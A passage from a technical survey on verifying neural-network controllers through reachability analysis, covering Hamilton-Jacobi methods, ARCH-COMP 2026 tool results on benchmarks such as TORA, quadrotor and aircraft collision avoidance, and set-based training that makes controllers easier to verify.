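| Unicycle | 4,981 s, volume 1,700 | 55 s, volume 151 | 125 s, volume 42 |
| Attitude control | 1,903 s, volume 373,000 | 91 s, volume 25,700 | 1,060 s, volume 125 |

Comparing volumes makes the improvement look larger in high dimensions. For attitude control, the refined box has almost 3,000 times less volume than HyBReach-MILP's box, but its sides are on average 3.8 times shorter. HyBReach-MILP also often reached the 900-second limit per solver call, and its unfinished optimisations gave looser bounds.

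Inner approximations of the must-set are harder to compute. The algorithms propose a box inside the outer approximation and then run an ordinary forward analysis from it. If the forward enclosure fits inside the target, every state in the box belongs to the must-set. There are three ways to propose a box:

- **SHARP** shrinks the outer box towards its centre until the forward test succeeds.
- **CRISP** samples points in the outer box, keeps those that lead into the target, and finds the largest box inside their convex hull.
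- **CLEAN** finds the largest box that contains none of the failed sample points, which helps if the must-set has holes.

CRISP and CLEAN remain sound because they use samples only to choose a candidate box, which they then prove with a forward enclosure. The size of the box they can prove depends on how tight that enclosure is. In the two-neuron example with the target [-0.6, 0.6], forward analysis with the linear relaxation can confirm boxes only up to a radius of 0.67, while an exact encoding confirms the full must-set, which has radius 1.

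Akinwande and colleagues reimplemented BURNS as the comparison method for inner sets. On TORA, BURNS returned larger sets than any of the new algorithms. With the medium-sized network, its set had 1.7 times the volume of CRISP's, but BURNS took 33 seconds, compared with 9 for CRISP, and did not check its result with a forward analysis. On the unicycle and attitude benchmarks, BURNS found no set with nonzero volume, even with up to 50 million samples for attitude control. CRISP found one in about two minutes for the unicycle and an hour and a half for attitude control.

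The FABRIC strategy uses these sets to shorten the forward analysis. It propagates the initial set forward for most of the time steps, and the goal set and avoid set A backward for the rest. The system reaches the goal if the last forward enclosure lies inside the inner must-set. It avoids A if every forward enclosure is disjoint from A and the last one is also disjoint from the outer may-sets.

For the unicycle, backward analysis covered only the last 3 of 50 steps. With the largest network, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds to check both requirements. FABRIC took 385 seconds for the goal and 409 seconds for the avoid set, making it 3.7 times faster in total. With the two smaller networks, it was a little over twice as fast. For attitude control, FABRIC was faster on the avoid set but slower on the goal, and it took about twice as long overall. For TORA, where forward analysis took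 only 2 to 3 seconds, adding backward analysis made FABRIC several times slower.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability describes safe states with a value function V instead of a box or polytope. V assigns a number to every state, and the sign of V(x) shows whether x is safe. The standard version finds all states from which the best possible controller could keep the system out of the avoid set, whatever the disturbance does. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives an overview.

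For example, suppose a car at distance p from a wall drives towards it at speed v and can brake at a rate of at most 1. Its shortest stopping distance is v²/2, so the value function is

V(p, v) = p − v²/2

This value is the distance left after the hardest possible braking. If p = 1.5 and v = 2, the value is -0.5. The car has not touched the wall, but no controller can prevent the crash. If a disturbance can weaken the braking by up to 0.2, the worst-case value is p − v²/1.6, and the car needs a distance of 2.5 instead of 2 to stop from speed 2.

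In general, the calculation starts from a function g that is zero or negative exactly in the avoid set, such as the distance to its boundary with a minus sign inside. It then treats control as a game between two players. The controller chooses u to make the final value of g as large as possible, and the disturbance w is an opponent that makes it as small as possible. The opponent may react instantly to the current command but cannot foresee later ones, which makes the result valid for the worst case. The value function solves the partial differential equation

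∂V/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V · f(x, u, w) = 0, with V = g at the deadline

The product ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. This equation covers states that end in the avoid set at the deadline, and a similar equation covers states that enter it earlier.

For the car without a disturbance, the gradient of V is (1, −v) and the state changes at the rate (−v, −u), where u is the braking rate, so V changes at the rate −v + vu. Full braking, u = 1, keeps V constant, and weaker braking lowers it. The command that achieves the maximum in the equation is optimal, so solving the equation also yields a controller that keeps the system safe from every state with a positive value, provided the controller has access to the true state.

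To analyse a learned controller, one can replace the control input u with the network's output κ(x), which leaves only the disturbance free to vary. The value function then identifies the states from which this network is safe. If the network holds each command between readings, the held command and the time since the last reading become additional state variables.

According to Bansal and colleagues, the method applies to general nonlinear dynamics and can represent sets of any shape. Handling a union of obstacles or a curved speed limit requires changing only the function g.

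Solvers usually store V on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per axis, V takes up 80 gigabytes for five variables and 8 terabytes for six, which is about the practical limit for a plain grid.

Some larger systems can be split into smaller ones. Bansal and colleagues report backward reachable sets for quadrotor models with six and ten state variables, which they computed by decomposing the dynamics into subsystems that may share states and controls. The decomposition is exact in some cases. In others, one can treat a shared variable as a disturbance, and the results are still guaranteed but more cautious. For linear systems, another method finds the value at a single state by solving an optimisation problem, without a grid.

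### Neural approximations of the value function

A neural network can store an approximate value function without a grid. Researchers train such networks to satisfy the partial differential equation at sampled points, or to match solutions computed in other ways. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, say that these approximations generally come with no guarantee of correctness. A small error near V = 0 can change the sign of V and make an unsafe state look safe. The paper mentions one method that trains a network and then certifies the states in a neighbourhood of each state of interest. The guarantee covers those neighbourhoods but not the network's whole map of safe states.

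In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) obtains a limited guarantee from the fact that a state's value can never exceed its current distance to the nearest obstacle. The network learns only a nonnegative correction, which the program subtracts from the directly computed distance. For the braking car, the distance is p and the right correction is v²/2.

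The network cannot label a state inside a known obstacle as safe, however badly it approximates the correction, but it can be wrong about states outside the obstacle. For example, if it returned a correction of 1 instead of 2 for the car at p = 1.5 and v = 2, the computed value would be 0.5, although a crash is unavoidable.

In simulations and hardware experiments with ground and flying robots, Derajić's learned functions avoided collisions better than geometric and hand-designed alternatives. Most of the methods were trained on data from a grid solver, which limited them to robot models with few state variables. The last method instead searches a tree of extreme commands, such as full braking or full acceleration, and extends the approach to systems with up to 13 state variables. It produces candidate safety functions, which would need a separate proof.

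### Sound bounds on a grid

Tabbara and colleagues point out that standard Hamilton-Jacobi solvers, which compute on a grid, generally do not account for the error the grid introduces. The solutions become exact only as the grid spacing approaches zero, so at any practical spacing the computed safe set may include unsafe states.

For discrete-time systems without disturbances, Tabbara and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound on the value function instead. They describe the avoid set with a function l that is positive outside it, and the goal with a function r that is positive inside it. The value of a starting state x₀ is the largest that any controller and arrival time t can make the smaller of these two numbers:

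- γᵗ r(xₜ), which measures how far inside the goal the system is on arrival.
- The smallest value of γˢ l(xₛ) for s from 0 to t, which measures the safety margin along the way.

The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later arrivals less weight. If a starting state has a positive value, some controller can reach the goal safely from it.

The algorithm divides the state space into cells. For each cell and command, it computes where the cell's centre goes in one step. Two states end up at most L times as far apart as they started, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, so every state in a cell of radius ε lands within Lε of where the centre lands. The algorithm lists all cells that this neighbourhood touches. It then repeatedly updates each cell's value, assuming that the system moves to the worst listed cell to find the lower bound and to the best one to find the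 upper bound.

A positive lower bound proves that a controller can reach the goal safely from every state in the cell. An upper bound of zero or less proves that no controller can do so from any state in the cell, provided the algorithm has checked every permitted command. If neither applies, the algorithm splits the cell and tries again. With a discount factor below 1, both bounds are valid after every update, so the user can stop the algorithm at any time.

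The lower bound also limits the arrival time. Suppose γ = 0.9, the lower bound for a cell is 0.5, and r is at most 1. The value on arrival at time t is at most 0.9ᵗ, which is below 0.5 once t exceeds six, so the controller the algorithm constructs must reach the goal within six steps. Until it does, l stays at 0.5 or above.

Tabbara and colleagues tested the algorithm on five systems with up to five state variables. The algorithm removes the uncertainty about the grid's error, but the grid still grows exponentially. Splitting only the undecided cells delays this growth without preventing it.

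### Choosing between shape and dimension

The spacecraft docking benchmark suits a grid method because its speed limit is curved and it has only four state variables. The method could define g as the permitted speed minus the actual speed. The main difficulty would be resolution, because cells near the fastest starting states would have to be small enough to separate safe speeds from unsafe ones.

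The airplane benchmark has too many state variables for a full grid, but its safety requirement consists only of upper and lower limits. Set propagation suits this kind of problem, especially when the initial set is known and a forward analysis is enough. Everett and colleagues applied their linear-programming method to a system with 270 state variables. The method returns boxes or polytopes whose face directions the user chooses in advance.

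## What current tools can prove on shared benchmarks

Many of the benchmarks discussed so far come from ARCH-COMP, the yearly tool comparison. In the July 2026 edition, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach attempted twelve benchmarks, which make up 23 tasks because some have several controllers or starting conditions. Sasaki and colleagues report that at least one tool reached a verdict for the full initial set on 21 tasks, with 14 verified and 7 falsified. No tool did so on the other two, spacecraft docking and CartPole, in which a network balances a pole on a moving cart.

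### What the comparison can show

Each team submits its tool as a Docker image, a package that contains the program and everything it needs to run. All the tools then run on the same machine, which has a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. The code and results are public, so anyone can repeat a run. If a tool is sound, a "verified" entry shows that the tool can prove that specification with suitable settings.

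The results are weaker evidence about which tool is best. Sasaki and colleagues say that they do not aim to rank the tools and that the choice of benchmarks may favour some. Running times also depend on the programming language. The published description of the server lists no graphics processor, although CROWN-Reach and immrax can use one. Teams also choose which tasks to enter. CORA has results for all 23, and immrax for only 6.

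The developers, who also wrote the report, tune their own tools. The CORA team adjusted its parameters for all the benchmarks, and the JuliaReach team changed the error tolerance, polynomial degrees and splitting from one benchmark to the next. The published times do not include the time spent finding these settings. An engineer with a new controller might need much longer, or might find no settings that work.

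The tools also do not always prove the same statement. For example, immrax assumes that the network reacts continuously, and JuliaReach assumes that the unicycle's disturbance is constant.

### Verdicts and times

The table gives the results for ten of the twelve benchmarks, with times in seconds. A dash means that the tool has no entry.

| Task | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
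|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | verified, 3.2 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 0.12 | verified, 0.49 |
| Unicycle | 4 | verified, 8.0 | verified, 10.5 | – | verified, 7.1 |
| TORA, ReLU | 4 | verified, 9.0 | verified, 2.9 | – | verified, 66 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4 | verified, 4.7 | verified, 7.1 | verified, 0.04 | verified, 0.15 |
| TORA, tanh | 4 | verified, 2.4 | verified, 5.9 | verified, 0.04 | verified, 0.12 |
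| Single pendulum | 2 | verified, 4.1 | verified, 0.65 | falsified, 0.03 | verified, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust | 4 | unknown, 5.6 | verified, 67 | – | verified, 825 |
| Double pendulum, more robust | 4 | falsified, 5.6 | falsified, 1.2 | – | falsified, 0.39 |
| Attitude control | 6 | verified, 5.2 | verified, 3.2 | contradictory, 0.92 | verified, 7.2 |
| Airplane | 12 | falsified, 6.8 | falsified, 6.1 | – | falsified, 1.9 |
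| Quadrotor | 12 | verified, 33 | verified, 3,466 | – | unknown |
| CartPole | 4 | smaller set verified, 227 | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown, 95 | – | – | unknown |

All four tools verified the adaptive cruise control benchmark within about three seconds. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and for 5 seconds the network-controlled car must stay behind it by at least 10 plus 1.4 times its own speed. At the start, the required distance is at most 52.3 and the actual distance is between 79 and 100. The proof covers only this braking manoeuvre, so the car might still get too close if the car ahead braked harder.

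The speed ranking of the tools can change even within one benchmark. On the TORA tasks with sigmoid and tanh controllers, JuliaReach was 20 to 30 times faster than CORA. On the task with the ReLU controller, JuliaReach took seven times as long as CORA because it had to split the initial set.

### How much of the initial set the proof covers

In the quadrotor benchmark, each coordinate of the initial position and velocity can be anywhere between -0.4 and 0.4. The quadrotor's altitude must settle between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the initial set and took almost an hour.

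JuliaReach could prove the property only when the six coordinates started between -0.004 and 0.004, and the proof took about 10 seconds. This range is 100 times narrower than the original in each coordinate, so the set has only a trillionth of the original volume. Simulations suggest that the controller works for the whole original set, but JuliaReach's enclosure was too loose to prove it.

The agreement between CORA and CROWN-Reach is useful because Wang and colleagues had found that CORA's computed sets for a quadrotor missed some simulated trajectories. The two tools use different methods, so a verdict they share is less likely to be false. However, their agreement does not show that CORA's enclosure contains every reachable state.

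CORA left the less robust double-pendulum controller undecided after less than 6 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 67 seconds and JuliaReach took about 14 minutes, both with splitting.

The tools verified the "less robust" double-pendulum controller and falsified the "more robust" one, but these results do not show which controller is better because the two have different specifications. In both cases, every state variable starts between 1.0 and 1.3. The less robust controller must keep them between -1.7 and 2 for one second, while the more robust one must keep them between -1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds.

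For CartPole, CORA's proof covers only 40 per cent of the permitted range of each state variable, or about 2.6 per cent of the initial set's volume. The cart's position and the pole's angle start up to 0.1 from their targets. Between 8 and 10 seconds later, both must be within 0.001 of them, so even a small error in the enclosure can make the proof fail.

CartPole also has many more control periods than the other benchmarks. The network issues a command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in 10 seconds. None of the 21 settled tasks has more than 50 control periods. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent commands make the enclosures looser because the tool has to pass the set through the network and the plant each time.

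### What the falsified collision-avoidance cases mean

Five of the seven falsified tasks belong to the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. One aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another and is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. Every second, a network issues one of nine advisories, such as "do not descend", and the pilot responds with an acceleration that the advisory permits. The aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps.

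The specification requires this for every permitted response by the pilot. To simplify the analysis, the tools may assume that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closest together. CORA and CROWN-Reach reached the same verdicts:

| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | verified | verified |
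| 22.5 | verified | falsified |
| 25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| 28.5 | falsified | falsified |

JuliaReach considered only the middle response and agreed on all four cases.

The full specification is false for the three faster descents, where the tested case was falsified, because one permitted sequence of responses is enough to violate it. It is still unproven for the slowest descent, where the tested case was verified, because a pilot could mix different responses, which could change the later advisories.

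At the two fastest descents, no network could satisfy the specification. Advisories permit an upward acceleration of at most a third of gravity, or about 10.7 feet per second squared. If the aircraft starts 129 feet above the other, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and immediately accelerates upwards at that limit, it is 108.9 feet above the other after one second and 99.5 feet above it after two. The tools correctly report a violation, but the starting condition causes it, not the network.

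At 22.5 feet per second, the same acceleration would keep the aircraft at least 105 feet apart. An immediate advisory to strengthen the climb permits only this acceleration, so in the benchmark's model a different network could have avoided the violation.

### The contradictory attitude-control result

In the attitude-control benchmark, a network controls the rotation of a rigid body, whose state must not enter an unsafe set within 3 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified that it does not. The results table for immrax lists the benchmark as falsified, but the accompanying text says that immrax verified it.

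*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) contains the same contradiction. Its discussion of the results states that immrax found counterexamples to both the attitude-control and single-pendulum specifications. Both editions plot a simulation that violates the single-pendulum specification, but for attitude control they show only a computed reachable set.

The 2026 benchmark description may add to the confusion, because it says that the system should not reach the unsafe set and then that the aim is to show that this specification "does not hold". Without a counterexample or a corrected entry, immrax's result is not evidence either way, and it does not affect the other tools' proofs because immrax analysed a different model.

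### Little change since 2025

The 2025 and 2026 editions used the same benchmarks and hardware. All four returning tools reached exactly the same verdicts in both years, so the main changes were in speed. JuliaReach improved the most:

| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU | 232 s | 66 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust | 2,399 s | 825 s |
| Unicycle | 16 s | 7 s |
| Single pendulum | 11 s | 4 s |

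Sasaki and colleagues attribute the improvement to a major revision of JuliaReach's Taylor-model software. Changes to the Julia programming language had slowed the old code, so some of the gain may be a return to earlier speeds. JuliaReach became slower on some tasks, however. Its time for attitude control, for example, rose from 5.7 to 7.2 seconds.

A fifth tool, NNV, took part in 2025 but not in 2026. It uses star sets and was usually slower than the others. For the single pendulum, it split the initial set into 1,400 pieces and needed 99 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed 0.6 seconds. Other tools had reached the same verdict on every task that NNV settled, so its absence did not leave any task unsettled.

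Progress was also slow between 2024 and 2025, when CORA verified one more task. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) describes GoTube, a statistical tool included in the 2024 edition. GoTube does not accumulate enclosure errors from one time step to the next, so it can handle larger initial sets and longer periods. However, its enclosures are guaranteed only with a chosen level of confidence, so a "verified" result may be wrong.

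### How large the networks are

The networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The airplane controller has the most inputs, with 12, and sends six commands to the plant. The collision-avoidance networks have the most outputs, with nine, one score for each advisory. The unicycle's network has 500 neurons in one hidden layer. The docking network has 512 neurons in two hidden layers and about 67,600 weights and biases.

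Sasaki and colleagues call these architectures "fairly simple" and note that tools can analyse some much larger networks in isolation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a separate competition on such problems. The CORA team entered benchmarks that included image classifiers for CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 input values each.

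Verifying a classifier typically means checking whether small changes to an image can change the predicted class, which requires analyzing only one pass through the network. In a closed loop, approximation errors build up over many passes, so a tool that succeeds on a large classifier may not be able to verify a controller of the same size.

This also explains why network size is not always the main obstacle. CORA verified the unicycle benchmark, whose controller has 500 hidden neurons, in 8 seconds, but could not verify the full CartPole task. Sasaki and colleagues say that future benchmarks should include larger networks, more complex plants and harder specifications.

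### Results from outside the competition

Shen and Chou compared their own tool, DiffReach, with immrax on the equations of a quadrotor. They ran both tools on a graphics processor with 128 random initial sets. The running times were similar, but up to 95 per cent of immrax's enclosures became infinitely large because of numerical overflow. The enclosures were still very loose even after they split the initial sets into 64 pieces.

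This comparison comes from the developers of a competing tool and tested immrax's interval method. In the 2026 competition, immrax used its newer polytope method for every task except adaptive cruise control. The comparison therefore shows a weakness of interval propagation, but the newest version of immrax may not share it. We can't check this directly from the competition results because immrax has no entry for the quadrotor.

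DiffReach can also handle many more state variables than the competition's benchmarks contain. Shen and Chou modelled six quadrotors connected by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables in total. DiffReach took about 0.2 seconds to compute an enclosure of their motion over 2 seconds. The enclosure's position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulations. Simulations can miss extreme states, so the true ranges may be wider than the simulated ones. These figures measure enclosure size and computing time, not whether a controller satisfies a specification.

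Long periods were harder to analyse, even for a single quadrotor with a neural controller. When Shen and Chou extended the analysis to five times its usual length, 42 per cent of the trajectories had infinitely large enclosures. Splitting the ranges of the three orientation angles into eight pieces reduced this to 24 per cent. It also reduced the median volume of the finite enclosures from 18.6 to 6.2 times that of the simulated states.

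Researchers who apply a tool to their own system can run into problems that do not appear in a competition. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), a case study, reports that CORA could not analyse the drone's full equations. In some attempts, the computed sets grew exponentially until the program crashed. CORA approximates the plant using matrices of first and second derivatives, and the paper attributes these problems to the matrices becoming too complex because the equations contain many nonlinear terms.

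Some difficulties were more practical. The drone's networks expected inputs scaled to a standard range, which CORA did not support, so the researchers added the scaling to the networks as extra layers. They also had to work in three programming languages because no single tool covered the whole task.

Shen and Chou also demonstrated DiffReach on hardware, although with a robot arm rather than a vehicle. They used it to plan the movements of a Kuka arm that pushed a T-shaped object towards a goal. The planner computed reachable sets for many possible movements and penalised those that could enter an unsafe region. It produced about ten plans per second, or five when it also refined the best one.

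The paper describes its hardware evaluation as qualitative and gives no success rate for it. The reachable sets also come from a learned model of how the object moves. The demonstration therefore shows that reachability analysis can be fast enough to run while a robot operates, but not that the physical arm is safe whichever state it starts in.

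## Training controllers that are easier to verify

The navigation task in the 2026 competition includes two controllers for the same robot. Their networks have the same architecture and differ only in training, with one trained by standard reinforcement learning and the other by a set-based method that allows for small errors in the measured state. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA verified the set-trained controller in 2.3 seconds, while verifying the standard controller took 412 seconds and required recursive splitting.

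Both controllers are therefore safe in the model, but they differ in how much computation the tool needed to prove it. The effect is not specific to CORA. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) tried four tools on a similar version of the task, which lasts 8 seconds instead of 6 and uses controllers with 32 neurons instead of 64 in the second hidden layer. The table gives the verification times in seconds.

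| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 | 2.0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 | 21 |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 4.5 |
| NNV | not verified | 1,903 |

### What makes a controller verifiable

A controller's verifiability is how closely a tool's enclosure follows the true reachable set when that controller is in the loop. It differs from performance, which is the reward the controller earns in ordinary operation, and from resistance to attacks, which means that a search for harmful disturbances or sensor errors finds none that do much damage. The tool's enclosures can be too loose for a proof even when the controller does well on both.

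The two-neuron controller from earlier sections, whose command is always −0.5x, shows how this can happen. For x between -1 and 1, a network with a single neuron gives exactly the same commands:

κ(x) = 0.5 − 0.5 ReLU(x + 1)

On this range x + 1 is never negative, so the neuron acts linearly and the tool doesn't have to approximate it. The enclosure for the single-neuron network therefore has a radius of 0.4, the true value, and the tool verifies that the state is in [-0.6, 0.6] after two steps. With the linear relaxation, the enclosure for the two-neuron network was too wide to prove this, although the two closed loops behave identically.

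Trained networks can differ in the same way. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) trained two controllers for a unicycle model, one with a strong penalty on the volume of the computed enclosures and one with a weak penalty. Their simulated trajectories were almost identical, but the CROWN verifier computed much tighter bounds for the controller trained with the strong penalty. A slower verifier might have obtained similar bounds for the other controller.

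### Training on sets of inputs

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how bad the network's outputs are. Adversarial training also searches for a harmful input close to each training input, and trains the network on both. The network learns to withstand the inputs that the search happened to find.

Set-based training, which Koller, Ladner and Althoff developed for neural networks in general, uses all the nearby inputs at once. For a network with one output, a training step works as follows:

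1. Replace the input x with a zonotope that contains every input within ε of x in each coordinate. Its centre is x, and it has one generator of length ε per coordinate.
2. Propagate the zonotope through the network with the same linear relaxation as in verification.
3. Compute the loss from the output zonotope, which has centre c and generators g₁, …, gₚ. If y is the desired output, the loss that Wendl and colleagues use is

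   E = ½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln D, where D = 2(|g₁| + … + |gₚ|)

4. Compute how the loss changes with the centre and with each generator. The derivative is c − y for the centre and (η/ε) · sign(gᵢ)/(|g₁| + … + |gₚ|) for gᵢ.
5. Pass these derivatives backwards through the same set operations to find how each weight affects the loss, then adjust the weights.

The first term of the loss pulls the centre of the output set towards the desired output. The second penalises the set's width D, with weight η. The logarithm comes from assuming that the output is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width D. Its probability density is then 1/D, and the negative logarithm of that is ln D.

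Each point of the output set gets its own gradient, so points on opposite sides of the centre move towards each other. Ordinary training computes one gradient for a single output.

For the two-neuron controller with inputs between -1 and 1, the output zonotope has generators -0.5, 0.125 and 0.125, so D is 1.5. The first generator represents the command's actual variation, and the other two are approximation errors. The penalty pushes all three towards zero equally because the loss contains only their total size. Training can therefore reduce D by making the controller react less to its input or by making the network easier to approximate. Replacing the network with the single-neuron version would reduce D to 1 without changing any command.

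### Set-based reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns from rewards rather than from a desired command for each state. Wendl and colleagues start from the deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm, which trains two networks together, an actor and a critic. The actor is the controller. The critic estimates the total future reward of each command in each state, and the actor learns to choose commands for which this estimate is high.

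In the set-based form, the program surrounds each observed state with a box of radius ε and propagates the box through the actor to get a zonotope of possible commands. It applies the centre of this zonotope to the simulated system and stores the result for training. When it later updates the actor, it moves the centre along the usual gradient towards a higher predicted reward and shrinks the generators.

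The algorithm has two versions. The first penalises only the size of the command set and trains the critic in the ordinary way. The second also propagates the command set through the critic and can penalise the spread of the predicted rewards. This allows the commands to vary more where the variation barely affects the reward.

Wendl and colleagues tested both versions on the navigation task, an inverted pendulum, and two quadrotor models, one that moves only up and down and one that moves in a vertical plane. They trained every controller with five random seeds and a perturbation radius of 0.1. They compared the results with those of standard training and several methods based on adversarial attacks.

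The main measure is a lower bound on the total reward that holds under every permitted perturbation. At each time step, the reward is minus a weighted distance from the target state. CORA encloses the reachable states, takes the worst state in each enclosure and adds up the resulting rewards, with later ones counting slightly less. Attacks give an upper bound on the worst-case total, because the worst case is at least as bad as any successful attack.

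The set-trained controllers could be verified for perturbations up to nine times as large as the other controllers could. On the simpler quadrotor, they could be verified even for perturbations larger than those used in training. Controllers trained against two of the attacks outperformed those with standard training under those attacks, but their guaranteed minimum rewards were no better.

Wendl and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects only against the attack it uses. A low guaranteed minimum isn't enough to establish this, because it could also result from a loose enclosure. The comparison does show that adversarial training did not make the controllers easier to verify.

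Set-based training helps partly by making the controller itself more robust. In one navigation example, small input perturbations made a standard controller hit an obstacle. A tighter enclosure would not fix this, because the fault is in the controller.

The method takes more computation than standard training. On the navigation task, ten training epochs took 2.4 seconds with standard training, 4.4 with the first set-based version and 12.4 with the second. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the first version took 344 seconds, nearly eight times as long as standard training. No existing tool can compute reachable sets for that robot, so Wendl and colleagues tested its controllers only with random noise and an attack, and the set-trained controllers did better. Even where tools work, set-based training doesn't guarantee a safe controller, so the result still has to be verified.

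### Putting a verifier inside the loss

Set-based training looks at one command at a time. Chaudhury and colleagues instead compute the reachable sets of the whole closed loop during training. In every training iteration, CROWN propagates the initial set through all the time steps and returns a box for each. The loss combines several measurements of these boxes:

- how much they overlap the goal and the obstacles;
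- how far their centres are from the goal;
- how large their volumes are;
- how much the box changes from one step to the next, late in the run.

The program can differentiate these bounds with respect to the network's weights and use the gradients to adjust the weights so that the boxes move or shrink. This requires no reward signal from the environment.

In one experiment, a unicycle had to reach a goal within 24 steps while avoiding two obstacles. A simple controller, whose commands were a linear function of the state plus a constant, avoided the obstacles in simulation, but its boxes overlapped one of them. A network with 64 hidden neurons reached the goal, and its boxes overlapped neither obstacle. The method also worked for a quadrotor model with six state variables over 20 steps.

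The last measurement in the list encourages the system to settle. In another unicycle experiment, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, so the system stays in the step 22 box from then on.

All these terms are penalties, so the optimiser can accept a small overlap with an obstacle in exchange for an improvement elsewhere. The guarantee comes from the usual check of the final boxes, and it covers only the discrete-time model.

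Chung and Kousik avoid the looseness of CROWN by representing a ReLU network's output set exactly as a hybrid zonotope. Both the input set and the unsafe region can be non-convex. Their loss measures how far the output set is from being safe. It equals 1 − r*, where r* is the smallest factor by which the input set can be scaled so that the output set touches the unsafe region. The network is safe exactly when r* is greater than 1.

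Suppose the inputs lie between -1 and 1, the network computes 2x, and outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe. The outputs become unsafe when x reaches 0.75, so r* is 0.75 and the loss is 0.25. If training changes the function to 1.2x, r* rises to 1.25 and the loss falls to -0.25, so the whole input set is safe with some margin.

Chung and Kousik's training method uses a linear program to decide how to change the weights, and stops once a mixed-integer program confirms that the output set and the unsafe region do not overlap. They contrast this with training on individual counterexamples, where fixing one unsafe point can make another unsafe, so the process may repeat without making progress. They used the method to train a controller that keeps a plant with linear dynamics inside a non-convex set. A proof for a nonlinear plant would also need an enclosure of the plant's motion.

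A network can pass the check without being useful, for example by always giving the same safe output. Chung and Kousik therefore designed their loss so that developers can combine it with other losses that reward useful behaviour.

### Learning from backward reachable sets

Another method computes safe sets before training and teaches the network to follow them. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) begin with one planned trajectory to the goal. They then work backwards from the goal, building a zonotope around each point on the trajectory. Every state in one zonotope has a permitted command that leads into the next zonotope, whatever the disturbance.

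The method then trains a separate network for each time step to send states towards the centre of the next zonotope. Each network is trained on 100 sampled states, 60 of them near the zonotope's boundary, where the task is hardest. For a car model with three state variables, training took between seven and nine minutes.

The zonotopes guarantee that a suitable command exists, but not that the network outputs it. Xu and colleagues say that the controller has no formal guarantee and that reachability tools scale too poorly to check so many time steps. They offer a statistical guarantee instead. In each of three test cases, all 1,000 simulated runs with random starting states and disturbances reached the goal safely. They use conformal prediction to infer from these runs that a new run will succeed with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent.

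This probability applies only if the new run comes from the same random process as the tests. Disturbances in the simulations were up to three times as large as the stated bound, but each was random and independent of the others. The result therefore doesn't cover a disturbance that pushes in the worst direction at every step, which a set-based proof would include.

The network sometimes succeeded where the zonotopes give no guarantee. When Xu and colleagues enlarged one starting zonotope by up to 30 per cent, all the simulated runs still reached the goal. In another case, an optimisation-based controller could not find a valid command from a state outside the starting zonotope, but the network drove the car safely to the goal.

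### Repairing a controller after verification fails

If a tool cannot verify a finished controller, retraining the controller may remove one problem and create others. Blocking the last command before a violation may not help either, because the violation may already be unavoidable by then. In that case, the repair has to change an earlier command.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present a method called ReachECO that finds such changes. It applies to controllers that divide the state space into finitely many boxes, called policy cells, and give one fixed command in each. The controllers in the experiments consist mainly of lookup tables and run as digital circuits, although developers can train them by gradient descent like ordinary networks. The repair works as follows:

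1. Propagate the reachable set forward, cutting it along the borders of the policy cells, until some part of it may become unsafe at the next step.
2. Search for other commands that would keep that part safe.
3. If there are none, go back one step and search for a safe sequence that is one step longer. Repeat until the search succeeds or fails at the initial set.
4. Find one command for each cell that satisfies all the repairs made so far, staying close to the original controller where possible.
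5. Continue the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Commands outside the repaired cells stay the same. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, and that any controller it returns is safe for the analysed period. If the reachable set stops growing, the controller is safe forever. An exhaustive version of the search finds a repair whenever the policy cells allow a controller that the verifier could prove safe. Trying every possible command usually takes too much computation, so the experiments used a short list of commands.

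In an adaptive cruise control task, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. It took about 19 seconds on average when only collisions were specified as unsafe and full braking was the only replacement command considered. When it was also given the states from which a crash was unavoidable, it took about 2 seconds and changed 8 per cent of the policy cells. Given the same information, a method that retrained the same controllers on counterexamples took 25 seconds and changed 97 per cent of the cells.

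ReachECO also certified three controllers for a version of the spacecraft docking problem. For the one with the most unsafe behaviour in simulation, it changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total. This does not settle the competition's docking benchmark, which concerns a particular tanh network.

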